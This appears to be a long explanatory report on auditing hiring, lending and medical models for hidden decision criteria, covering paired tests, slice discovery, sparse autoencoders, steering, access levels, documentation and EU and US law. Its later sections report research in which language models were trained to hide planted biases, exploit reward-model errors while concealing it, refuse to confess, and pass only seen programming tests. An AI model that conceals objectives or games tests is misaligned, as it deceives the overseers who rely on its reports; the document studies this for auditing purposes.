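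The program can miss hidden criteria when a model comments on everything, because it counts a property as cited even if the model mentions it only to dismiss it. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast often guessed applicants' ethnicity from their names and said so. In the admissions task, the program discarded 87 per cent of the candidate criteria for this model at step 5 and reported no effects. An auditor should therefore keep a list of the discarded criteria and test those too.

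Of the 52 reported effects, 17 have 95 per cent confidence intervals that include zero. This is not much of a reason to doubt that those effects exist, because all 52 had passed a paired test with a strict correction. Arcuschin and colleagues calculated the intervals with a method meant for two separate groups of people, which ignores the pairing. In the earlier career break example, where the effect was 2 points, such a method gives an interval from −1.0 to 5.0, while a method for pairs gives 0.6 to 3.4.

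The effect sizes are less certain. For one model, Gemma 3 12B, the team had three sets of pairs written for each of nine properties. The estimated preference for women was 2.0 points with two of the sets and 0.2 with the third. A property can also have an effect even if the program doesn't report it. In the same experiment, willingness to relocate was worth 2.2 to 3.1 points, although it was one of the properties the team had chosen because the program hadn't reported them. Repeated runs of the whole program also gave different results. In five runs on the loan task, it found an effect of sex every time, but an effect of minority ethnicity only twice.

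To measure how much the program misses, the team planted biases in Gemma 3 27B by secretly instructing it to approve or reject loans according to some property and not to reveal this in its reasoning. The program detected 34 of the 40 planted biases (85 per cent) and identified the direction of each correctly. It missed the other six because it wrongly classified the property as one the model had cited.

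This result provides little evidence of how well the program proposes candidate criteria. The team chose the planted properties from those the program had already proposed, so it couldn't have missed them. The team also instructed the model to "always" approve or reject based on the planted property, which should be far easier to detect than a preference worth 3 points.

Nobody has measured how often o3 fails to propose a criterion. It can propose properties that don't appear in its 30 cases, but it has no examples of them to work from. A property shared by 1 per cent of applicants would appear in a random set of 30 only about a quarter of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding candidates from human experts.

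One remedy is to show the proposer how the audited model behaves. *RewardExplainer* (2026) applies this method to reward models, which developers use to score answers when training language models. It proposed explanations for the scores of 50 pairs of answers, then tested them with altered versions of the answers. Six broad explanations remained, including preferences for padding and for prestigious-sounding language. *BiasScope* (2026) similarly searches for unknown biases in models that judge other models' answers. It starts with a short list of known biases, which a language model extends by analyzing the judge's mistakes.

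### Starting from the model's errors

Slice discovery searches for slices, which are groups of cases that have something in common, where the model makes unusually many errors. It doesn't need a list of properties at the start. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, a tube used to treat it, and the models learn to rely on the tube.

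Suppose that 800 of 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung have a drain. The model detects the condition in 780 of these patients, but in only 100 of the 200 without a drain. It finds 88 per cent of cases overall but misses half of the patients who haven't had this treatment. If the hospital hasn't recorded who has a drain, nobody can compare the two groups directly.

Domino, the method that Eyuboglu and colleagues developed, first converts each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that similar images get similar numbers. It then groups images that have similar embeddings and led the audited model to make similar mistakes. The embeddings come from a model trained on both images and text, so phrases can have embeddings too. Domino describes each group with a phrase whose embedding is close to the group's. In this case, the phrase might be "no chest drain".

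Researchers tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with a known slice of the data on which a model did badly. Domino identified 36 per cent of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave the slice's exact name in 35 per cent of settings. The researchers had built every slice from a property that the dataset already named, so real flaws may be harder to describe.

Grouping errors is difficult partly because they don't always have a common cause. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) points out that a random set of misclassified images has a high error rate, but the images are unlikely to have anything in common. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes having people label a few of the errors to guide the grouping, and tries this on models that detect toxic comments.

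The descriptions may also be wrong. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) objects that methods like Domino get their descriptions from a separate model, which may name something the audited model doesn't use. Its alternative applies to models that first predict a set of named concepts, such as "dark skin", and then base the diagnosis on them. An auditor can change the predicted value of a concept and see whether the diagnosis changes. In the paper's experiments, this recovered known flaws better than earlier methods. However, few decision systems predict named concepts first, and the method can name only concepts in the model's set.

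Slice discovery also requires the correct answer for every case, because otherwise there are no errors to group. An employer doesn't know how well the applicants it rejected would have done. In the health programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the recorded answers measured cost rather than illness, so grouping the model's errors would probably not have revealed that it was passing over sicker people.

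### Starting from the decisions

When there are no correct answers, an auditor can look for whatever predicts the decisions themselves. Ludwig and Mullainathan did this with judges' decisions, using people to put the pattern into words. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, present a method called HypotheSAEs that automates a similar process for text. An auditor with thousands of cover letters, and a record of which ones the software selected, could use it as follows:

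1. Convert each letter into an embedding.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each embedding from a few features. It can choose from perhaps a thousand features, but only a few can be active in any one letter, which encourages each to stand for a single recognisable theme.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the decision from the features, with a penalty that reduces most of their weights to zero. Keep the features that remain.
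4. Show a language model some letters in which a feature is strongly active and some in which it is weakly active, and ask what distinguishes them.
5. Check on new letters whether the description predicts the decision.

The fifth step is needed because a feature may predict decisions well while its description does not. Write S for the difference in selection rate between letters with and without a property. Movva and colleagues prove that

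S(description) ≥ S(feature) − (1 − m) / q.

Precision is how often the feature is active in letters that fit the description, and recall is how often the description fits letters in which the feature is active. The smaller of the two is m. The smaller of the share of letters in which the feature is inactive and the share that don't fit the description is q. Both shares are usually close to 1.

Suppose the software selects letters with a certain feature 20 percentage points more often than others, and that m is 0.85 and q is 0.95. The formula then guarantees a difference of only about 4 points for letters that fit the description. The real difference may well be larger, but the auditor has to measure it.

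The researchers tried the method on news headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. It produced 20 hypotheses for each, and 45 of the 60 were significant on texts held back for testing, compared with 24 for the best of three other methods. For the headlines, the task was to predict which of two versions got more clicks. Headlines that referred to surprise or shock were 16 percentage points more likely to win than those that didn't, and headlines with a question for the reader were 12 points less likely. Analysing the congressional speeches, including 114,000 used for training, took 18 minutes and cost $1.29.

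None of these experiments audited a decision system. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are especially good at discovering unknown concepts, even if other methods are better for acting on known ones, and list auditing among the possible uses. Researchers have already used sparse autoencoders to compare language models' behaviour. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, reports that Grok-4 asked users for more details 45.6 percentage points more often than GPT-5 did.

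A feature can predict decisions without influencing them, as car ownership did in the earlier lending example, so the auditor still needs a paired test of each description.

Opposite effects can also cancel out, as in the earlier example of career breaks and job types. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the third step so that an analyst can account for such conditions when selecting features. In that example, the analyst has to suspect that job type matters, but not that career breaks do.

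### What each approach could find

The table compares the three approaches on criteria from this and earlier sections. The first column of answers refers to Arcuschin and Chanin's program.

| Criterion | Proposals from the cases | Slice discovery | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal tone in a loan request | Found in two models | Only if it leads to wrong predictions about repayment | Yes, if tone varies enough in the records |
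| A chest drain in an X-ray | Only if the proposer thinks of it and a program can edit the image | Yes, if enough patients have no drain | Possibly, with features learned from images |
| Easy access to care, when the label is cost | Only if the proposer thinks of it | Unlikely, since the model predicts cost accurately | Only if the records contain signs of it |
| A career break that helps for one job and hurts for another | No, if the test combines both jobs | Only if it leads to recorded errors | Yes, if the auditor separates the jobs |
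| A career break that matters only for one applicant in a thousand | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

An auditor with a record of decisions could use a sparse autoencoder to find candidate criteria, then test them with the later steps of Arcuschin and Chanin's program. This would catch some criteria that o3 would never propose, such as a preference for a turn of phrase that seems irrelevant to the job. An auditor without past decisions could first create a record by running the system on a large set of applications.

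All three approaches rely on a model trained on language to put the criterion into words, which it may do badly. With slice discovery or a sparse autoencoder, the auditor still has a group of cases and can ask someone who knows the field what the cases have in common. With o3, the auditor has no such group for a property that the model omits.

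## What access to the model's internals and training records adds

Most of the audits so far have used only a system's inputs and outputs. An auditor with more access could also examine the model's internals, or the data and tests behind it. That access could help the auditor test a candidate criterion more thoroughly or find one that nobody has thought of. The evidence is better for the first use than the second.

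### Kinds of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

- Black-box access lets auditors submit cases and see the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible answer.
- White-box access covers everything inside the model. Auditors can read its weights and internal activity, alter them, and train the model further.
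- Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code, documentation and results of the developer's own tests.

White-box access can help because queries can prove a fault exists but can't rule one out, since nobody can try every input. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. An auditor could compare its answers to conservatives and liberals for weeks and still miss the topic on which the answers differ. If no classifier could tell the users' politics from the model's internal activity, that would be stronger evidence that the model treats them alike. But a classifier that succeeded wouldn't show that the model treats them differently, because a model can compute a property without using it.

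Outside-the-box access mainly helps auditors decide what to test. If they know which tests the developer has already run, they can concentrate on the gaps. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives an example from Facebook. Around 2017, one of the formulas that ranked posts gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists later found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Someone who had read the formula could have asked much earlier whether it favored such posts.

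Cen and Alur nevertheless argue that black-box access is the necessary minimum. The same training data, training procedure or network design can produce many different models, as the hundred copies of BERT showed, so knowing these doesn't establish how the finished model behaves. Auditors need the trained model itself for that, and querying it is like crash-testing a car. A black-box test also still works after the company replaces its model, as long as the inputs and outputs keep the same form. But it can't reveal why the developers made their choices, which matters where the law considers intent.

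In two of the earlier cases, training records could have suggested what to test. An auditor who knew that the health programme's label was spending could have asked whether spending was a fair measure of illness. In the COVID-19 case, an auditor who knew that the positive and negative images came from different collections would have had reason to check the images for marks of their source.

### Pushing a model along an internal direction

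As a language model reads an application, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers. Researchers often find that a concept such as gender corresponds to a direction in these numbers. Adding a list that points in that direction, called a steering vector, can make the model behave as though the text were more feminine, without changing a word of it. Cyberey and colleagues turned this into an audit. To test a credit model for gender, they proceed as follows:

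1. Run the model on sentences that suggest a woman or a man to varying degrees, and record its internal activity.
2. Subtract the average activity for neutral sentences. Combine the rest into a vector v, giving more weight to sentences that the model itself links strongly with one sex.
3. Remove any mention of sex from the loan applications.
4. Run the model on each application. At one layer, cancel whatever part of the activity already lies along v, then add λv, with λ going from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine).
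5. Fit a straight line to the outputs. Its slope is the model's sensitivity to gender.

The fourth step replaces the activity h with

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv,

where v̂ is v scaled to a length of 1, and ρ is how far h already lies along it compared with neutral sentences. If the average predicted chance of bad credit fell from 38 per cent at λ = −1 to 32 per cent at λ = 1, the slope would be −3 percentage points.

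The team tried this on 1,000 German loan applications with four fairly small language models. They also ran two ordinary paired tests, one stating the applicant's sex and one adding a first name used almost entirely by one sex. The table gives the effect of being a woman on the predicted chance of bad credit, in percentage points.

| Model | Stated sex | First name | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 |
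| Ministral 8B | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 |

An auditor who changed only the stated sex would have found almost no effect in Llama 3.1 and would have got the direction of the effect wrong in Fin-Llama3, a model adapted for finance. The results from changing names support the steering results for both models. They also show that an auditor with black-box access could have found much of the effect by changing names instead of the stated sex. The effect sizes from steering and from changing names aren't strictly comparable, because the steering slope covers only half the distance from the masculine end to the feminine end and depends on how the team scaled the vector.

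Steering doesn't always report more bias. In the admissions and medical tasks, both methods found differences of less than 1 point for most models.

The methods differed most in simulated trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said. Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, convicted 2.9 points more often when the words were in African American English instead of mainstream White English. Steering the same model towards "Black" gave a slope of 19.7 points.

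### What else the direction may carry

In the credit task, a better edit confirmed the steering result, but in the trials no edit did. When the team stated the defendant's race, all four models convicted Black defendants less often, by 6 to 15 points, whereas steering towards "Black" raised convictions in all four. Cyberey and colleagues take the disagreement between edits as a sign that text edits are unreliable. It could also mean that the steering vector contains something besides race. They built it from sentences in the two dialects, some from Twitter, so it might also reflect informality or any other difference between the two sets.

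A second vector, made from texts that people had written as themselves and as members of another race, gave slopes within about half a point of the first for three of the models. For Saul-7B, the slope was 4.6 with the second vector and 19.7 with the first, perhaps because the two vectors came from different layers. Agreement between the vectors suggests that the method is stable, but both could contain the same unwanted content.

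The team checked for side effects in the credit task by measuring how much of the variation in the predictions each other input, such as credit history or savings, accounted for. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07. This is good evidence that the gender vector didn't affect how the model used those inputs, though the check can't detect a change involving something the applications don't list.

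*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) describes steering vectors as entangled, with several concepts in a single direction. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) found directions that reliably indicate a concept's presence but suppress the concept when researchers steer the model with them. An auditor who relied on such a direction could report a bias against the wrong group.

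One safeguard is to steer the model equally strongly in other directions. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) did this with vectors that make a model perform a particular task. In a Llama model, the right vector scored 0.82 on the paper's scale of effect, and four others scored between −0.32 and 0.09. In a Qwen model, the right vector scored 0.54, but three comparison vectors scored between 0.61 and 0.67. If an auditor's "gender" vector changed a lender's decisions no more than vectors for unrelated concepts did, the result would be little evidence that the lender's model uses gender.

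### Taking a direction out

Karvonen and Marks did the reverse with the hiring models that favoured Black candidates and women. Instead of pushing a model towards one group, they gave every candidate the same neutral value. At each layer, they found the direction u that separates the average activity for the two groups, and the midpoint b between the groups' averages along it. While the model read a résumé, they replaced its activity h with

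h′ = h − (h·u − b)u,

where h·u is the position of h along the direction. If one group averages 4 along u and the other 2, every candidate gets a 3.

In four models with openly available weights, this reduced the gaps, one of which had been 11 percentage points, to less than 1 point in most cases and always to less than 2.5. The average acceptance rate in settings without bias changed by at most 1.8 points. On a general knowledge test, three of the models lost between 0.1 and 1.1 points, and the fourth, Gemma 3 12B, lost 3.7. A cruder version that set the value to zero damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they could no longer give valid answers.

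Removing a direction also tests what the model uses. The researchers found the race direction in a separate set of invented scenarios, yet removing it greatly reduced the preference for résumés that listed Howard or Morehouse. If the models had favoured those colleges only for their academic strengths, removing the direction should have made little difference. The direction could still include other things the models associate with race, such as social class, so the test doesn't prove that race itself caused the preference.

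Both methods can test only a concept that the auditor has already named.

### Auditors who don't know what to look for

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit errors in the reward models that score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about this objective. Three discovered it using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke the model, and searches of its training data.

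Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) recount in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to queries failed. This is weak evidence about access in general because only one team failed, and it can't separate the value of the data from the value of the weights. The data were also unusually helpful in this case. The developers had taught the model about the errors through documents that described them, so a team that found the right documents could read about the flaw in plain English.

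In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game many times. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user, inventing citations, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The copies learned each behaviour from either example conversations or invented documents about it. The researchers then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the copies not to confess. This produced four models for each behaviour, 56 in total.

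The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, had to find a hidden behaviour without being told what it was. It could chat with the model and use one extra tool, and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues a piece of raw text, many prompts | 58.0% |
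| Model writes the user's next message, many prompts | 53.2% |
| Auditor writes the start of the model's answer, many prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals, but they do require more control over the text than an ordinary chat window gives. In each, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts. The same techniques didn't help when the agent had to write its own prompts.

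White-box tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They lowered the rate by about 4 points for document-trained models with the stronger training. The hardest models had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, and no tool improved the agent's results on them by more than 2.1 points.

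### Why a useful signal didn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could reveal good evidence without improving the agent's guesses, partly because the agent often didn't use its tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered the basic text-completion tool, the agent never used it.

Some tools also distracted the agent. Steering models towards honesty often produced reports of faults the models didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. When the agent had summaries from Petri, it questioned the model directly about a third as often as it did without them.

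Even with a good clue from the model's internals, an auditing agent can have trouble naming the criterion, as human auditors do. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the specific tests it had seen. A sparse autoencoder found activity related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was an excellent clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for the cheating. In another case, the clue was very close to the answer. A sparse autoencoder found features about AI regulation, and the agent identified the model's bias against such laws in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool.

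*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) also reports that the results of automated audits can depend on the context the auditing agent receives. Reports of these audits should therefore list the agent's tools and instructions along with its findings.

### How planted behaviours differ from accidents

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than criteria that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their extra training was narrow, and that narrow training tends to change a small, readable part of a model. A preference that a hiring model picks up from millions of past decisions might be spread much more widely through the model. Half of their models were also trained on documents describing their own behaviour, which helps to explain why the text-completion tool found that behaviour in over 80 per cent of runs on those models. A screening model that penalises career breaks would have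 no such documents in its training data.

A reader can often recognise flattery in a single conversation, but a preference that changes 3 decisions in 100 shows only when many applications are compared. The models with planted behaviours are harder to audit in one respect, because their developers trained them to keep the behaviour secret. A model with an accidental criterion has usually had no such training, but it may also be unable to describe the criterion. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model without any.

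### When queries are enough

For small models, access to the weights may add nothing. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, found that GPT-6 Astra described simulated clinical networks of up to 38,401 weights equally well whether or not it could see the weights, as long as it could run calculations. Those networks had at most 20 inputs, all separate numbers, so an auditor could vary each one at will, which isn't possible with the contents of a résumé.

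How much access helps also depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their size, their number of queries and how much of the audited model they could see. One task was to estimate the gap between the model's average predictions for two groups. With auditors of reasonable size, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, whereas seeing the model's internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs.

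Another task was to detect lies by large language models. An auditor given 3,000 replies but no internal activity had an AUC of 0.90. One given only 100 replies and the activity of a single layer reached 0.92. With all the layers and 3,000 replies, the average AUC was 0.99, but it fell to 0.67 on kinds of lies that the auditors hadn't trained on. Internal access therefore helped much more with familiar problems than with unfamiliar ones.

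Access mattered most when the developer might cheat. In this task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different case, chosen to reverse the decision while looking plausible. Auditors who saw only the decisions did no better than chance, however many queries they made. Access to the score behind each decision raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and access to the layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it still carried traces of the case the developer had actually submitted.

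## What organisations can document

Outside auditors usually arrive after a system is in use. By then the developers may have changed jobs, and the company may have deleted the training data or replaced the model. How much an auditor can still find out depends partly on what people wrote down while building the system.

### Auditing before release

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, proposed that companies audit their own systems during development and keep documents from every stage. Their framework has five stages:

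1. Scoping: the auditors establish what the system is for, whom it could affect and how badly.
2. Mapping: they record who built which part, interview the engineers and start a list of ways the system could fail.
3. Collecting documents: they gather datasheets, which describe where the training data came from, and model cards, which describe a model's intended use and its performance for different groups. If a document is missing, they ask the product team to write it or write it themselves.
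4. Testing: they try to provoke the failures on the list, then rank each risk by how likely and how serious it is.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with the company's stated principles and agree on repairs with the engineers. The company may also decide to abandon the product.

The framework borrows from industries that have kept such records for decades. US law requires medical device makers to keep a design history file, which documents the device's design, testing and changes. Raji and colleagues propose an equivalent for algorithms, so that someone can later reconstruct the key decisions. The list of possible failures comes from safety engineering, where a team goes through a design and asks how each part could fail.

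This list may not help much with hidden criteria, because it starts from known problems with similar data and models. Raji and colleagues try to widen it with "what if" questions and reviewers from different backgrounds. They also want auditors to ask the engineers what the system's measurements leave out. Asking this might have exposed the flaw in the health programme that Obermeyer's team studied.

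Raji and colleagues' two worked examples are invented products, a photo booth that detects smiles and a tool that screens families for child abuse, so they don't show how many flaws an internal audit finds in practice. Internal auditors can examine training data and unreleased models that companies usually keep from outsiders, but they share an interest with the people they are auditing. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that their audits could turn into reputation management. They note that in industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, internal audits are only one of several required checks.

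Companies can also follow ISO/IEC 42001, a general standard published in 2023 that sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. A company can pay an outside body to certify that it meets these requirements. The certificate covers the company's procedures, so it is little evidence about what any particular model selects on.

### A record for a CV screener

Suppose a haulage company, Marlow Freight, receives 20,000 applications a year for warehouse supervisor jobs. It trains a model to score the CVs and passes the top 40 per cent to its recruiters. The company and its figures are invented. The table follows the order in which the company would build the system.

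| What to record | Marlow's entry | Later question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intended criteria | Experience of leading a team, a forklift licence, willingness to work nights | Did anyone choose this criterion? |
| Label, and the reason for it | "Still employed after a year and rated satisfactory by the depot manager." Rejected "was hired", which would have copied past recruiters | What does the label leave out? |
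| Origins of the data | 6,200 supervisors hired at nine depots from 2019 to 2025. No outcomes for rejected applicants | Could a depot, a period or a manager have left a mark on the data? |
| Alternative models | Three, compared below | Could a less discriminatory model have done the job? |
| Criteria tested | Four, listed below | What did the audit rule out, and how firmly? |
| Criteria not tested | Age, disability, length of CV, any combination of properties | Where should the next auditor start? |
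| Auditor's access | Unlimited queries and the training data, but not the weights | What could the audit have missed? |
| Decision log | Each CV as the model received it, the job description, score, threshold, model version and recruiter's decision, kept for four years | Has the system treated some applicants differently in a way nobody suspected? |
| Monitoring triggers | Any group's impact ratio below 0.85 in a quarter, recruiters reversing over 5 per cent of appealed rejections, or any retraining | When should somebody have looked again? |
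| Reasons and appeals | Two main reasons for each rejection. A recruiter rereads the CV on request and logs the result | Were the stated reasons true? |

The entry for the label records the option Marlow turned down and who gave the ratings. If it had read only "job performance", a later auditor might not have thought to ask whether some depot managers favoured people like themselves.

Marlow compared three alternative models. The last column shows the lowest ratio among the groups of applicants.

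| Model | AUC | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole CV | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Reads the CV without the address and hobbies | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Adds up points for eight facts | 0.72 | 0.89 |

Marlow chose the second model, which is as accurate as the first and does less harm. This comparison matters in American employment law because a practice that serves the business can still be illegal if the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact on a protected group. Others can check the comparison later only because Marlow looked for alternatives and kept the models it rejected.

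Two developers, a recruiter and an outside auditor proposed forty candidate criteria for Marlow to test. There was time to test four, using paired tests on version 2 of the model. The last column shows the smallest difference each test could detect, calculated from the earlier sample-size formula with a power of 80 per cent and a Bonferroni correction for four tests.

| Change to the CV | Pairs | Decisions that flipped | Net effect on selection rate | Smallest effect the test could reliably detect |
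|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's name instead of a man's | 4,000 | 8% | −0.4 points | 1.5 points |
| One-year career break | 2,000 | 10% | −3.0 points | 2.4 points |
| Membership of a trade union | 2,000 | 6% | −0.3 points | 1.8 points |
| Phrasing typical of a non-native speaker | 1,000 | 10% | −2.0 points | 3.3 points |
| No change (identical copies) | 2,000 | 3% | 0 | |

The finding about the career break is clear, so Marlow hides the dates of past jobs from the model and retrains it. Marlow then has to repeat all four tests, because the results in the table apply only to version 2.

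The result for non-native phrasing is not statistically significant after the correction, so an organisation could truthfully state in a short public summary that the test found no significant effect. But the estimate is a loss of 2 points, and the test could reliably detect only a loss of 3.3 or more. If the record includes these figures, the next auditor can work out that about 2,800 pairs would be enough to detect a 2-point effect.

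The record should also include the 36 proposals that nobody tested and the reasons they weren't tested. Marlow skipped age because it couldn't make an applicant look older without also adding experience, a problem that Arcuschin and Chanin's program also had. Somebody may later find a way to change an applicant's apparent age without adding experience.

If a log contains only scores, an auditor can compare selection rates but can't repeat a decision. Repeating a decision requires the CV exactly as the model received it, the job description, any instructions, and a working copy of the model. A company that rents a language model from an outside developer may be unable to keep a copy, and the developer may withdraw the version the company used. In that case, the logged outputs are the only evidence of how the old version behaved.

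**Learning from appeals.** Slice discovery needs cases where the system was wrong, but employers seldom know which rejections were mistakes. Appeals can identify some of them. If recruiters reverse a rejection after rereading the CV, the employer can add the case to a collection of likely errors, and an auditor can then look for features the cases share.

However, people who appeal may differ from those who don't, so Marlow could also have its recruiters read a random 1 per cent of the CVs the model rejects, without seeing the scores. With 12,000 rejections a year, that is a manageable 120 CVs, but a sample this small would take years to reveal a rare criterion.

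The reasons given to applicants need their own check. If Marlow takes them from SHAP values, they may be wrong for the reasons Bilodeau and colleagues gave. Marlow can test a sample by correcting the stated fault in each CV and resubmitting it. If an applicant supposedly failed for lack of a forklift licence, but adding one to the CV doesn't change the score, the stated reason was false.

### Using only models that people can read

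Marlow could have avoided much of this work by choosing the points system, which is slightly less accurate but has criteria anyone can read. In a 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should use models with readable criteria for high-stakes decisions, instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She reasoned that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. For example, the surrogate with an R² of 0.99 missed a penalty for 1 per cent of applicants.

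Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, at least when the inputs are a table of meaningful facts. For example, one short list of rules predicts that a defendant will be arrested again within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, the secret score that Tan and colleagues had to audit through a rough copy. Rudin suggests that this is common, because when many different models fit the data about equally well, as D'Amour and colleagues also found, some are likely to be simple. A company that wants to sell an opaque model should at least have to report how well readable ones performed.

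For loan applications and other tabular data, I see little objection to using a readable model except the cost of building it. A company can build one and test how much accuracy it would lose by switching.

A readable rule can still be unfair. Anyone who reads the three rules can see that they use previous offences, but not whether the police record offences more often in some districts than in others.

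The argument is harder to apply to text and images. A single pixel means nothing by itself, and nobody could take in even a simple weighted sum of 50,000 words. Rudin and colleagues have built image networks that explain each classification by pointing to similar patches in the training images. If such a network matched two X-rays by their printed letters, a doctor would spot the problem at once. But if it matched two patches of lung, the doctor might not be able to tell whether it was responding to a shadow or to the sharpness of the picture.

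As a compromise for CVs, a language model could extract the eight facts from each CV, and the points system could then add them up. The language model might still have a hidden criterion. For instance, it might be more likely to record leadership experience for people who write well. But Marlow could check the extracted facts against a recruiter's reading, because whether a CV mentions leading a team has a right answer and an overall score does not.

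### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes many of these records compulsory for "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring and credit scoring. The provider, the company that develops the system, must document what the system optimises for, the reasons for the main design choices, where the training data came from and how it was labelled. The documentation must include dated and signed test reports, and the provider must keep it for ten years. The system must also log its operation automatically, and both the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

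These duties have not begun. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards companies need to show compliance were late, so *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act. The new date for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring and lending, is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cooley.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system already on the market by then has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Retraining the same design on newer data may not count as a substantial modification, even though the retrained model can have different selection criteria.

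The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data that is likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A provider could meet this duty without checking whether its model favours short sentences or former bakers.

European law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health, religion and certain other matters, which makes it hard to compare how a system treats different groups. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. Article 4a of the amendment extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems, but does not require them to look for bias.

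The permission applies only where using the data is strictly necessary. The European Commission had proposed a looser test, but the EU's data protection bodies recommended strict necessity in January 2026, as the National Law Review reports, and the final text kept that standard. The organisation must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. It must limit access to the data, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

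These safeguards protect applicants' privacy, but they can make a later audit harder. An auditor with a new question two years later may find that the company has had to delete the data on ethnicity. The article also forbids giving other parties access to the data, which could make it difficult to involve an outside auditor. Neither problem arises for age or sex, which are not on the list of specially protected data.

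A company that turns another company's general-purpose AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. Under the amended Act, the original provider must supply documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. A hiring company that ignores such a notice could end up responsible for a model it knows very little about.

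### Reasons for refusing a loan in the United States

American lenders must already disclose the principal reasons for turning down an application, according to the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for these rules (CFPB).

America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains that a lender can't just cite internal policy or a low credit score as the reason for an adverse action. But the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

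The commentary also requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons even if applicants can't see how they relate to repaying a loan, and gives the age of a car as an example. In principle, this rule could reveal a hidden criterion, because thousands of refusals that cited the age of a car would attract attention. But the lender can disclose only the reasons it knows about. If it gets them from an unreliable explanation of an opaque model, it may give applicants the wrong reasons in good faith.

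In *Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB warned lenders that choosing reasons from the standard checklist was sufficient only if those reasons were specific and were the principal ones. The agency withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with a 2022 circular on credit decisions by complex algorithms and a 2024 circular on algorithmic scores in hiring (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). Lenders still have a duty to give reasons.

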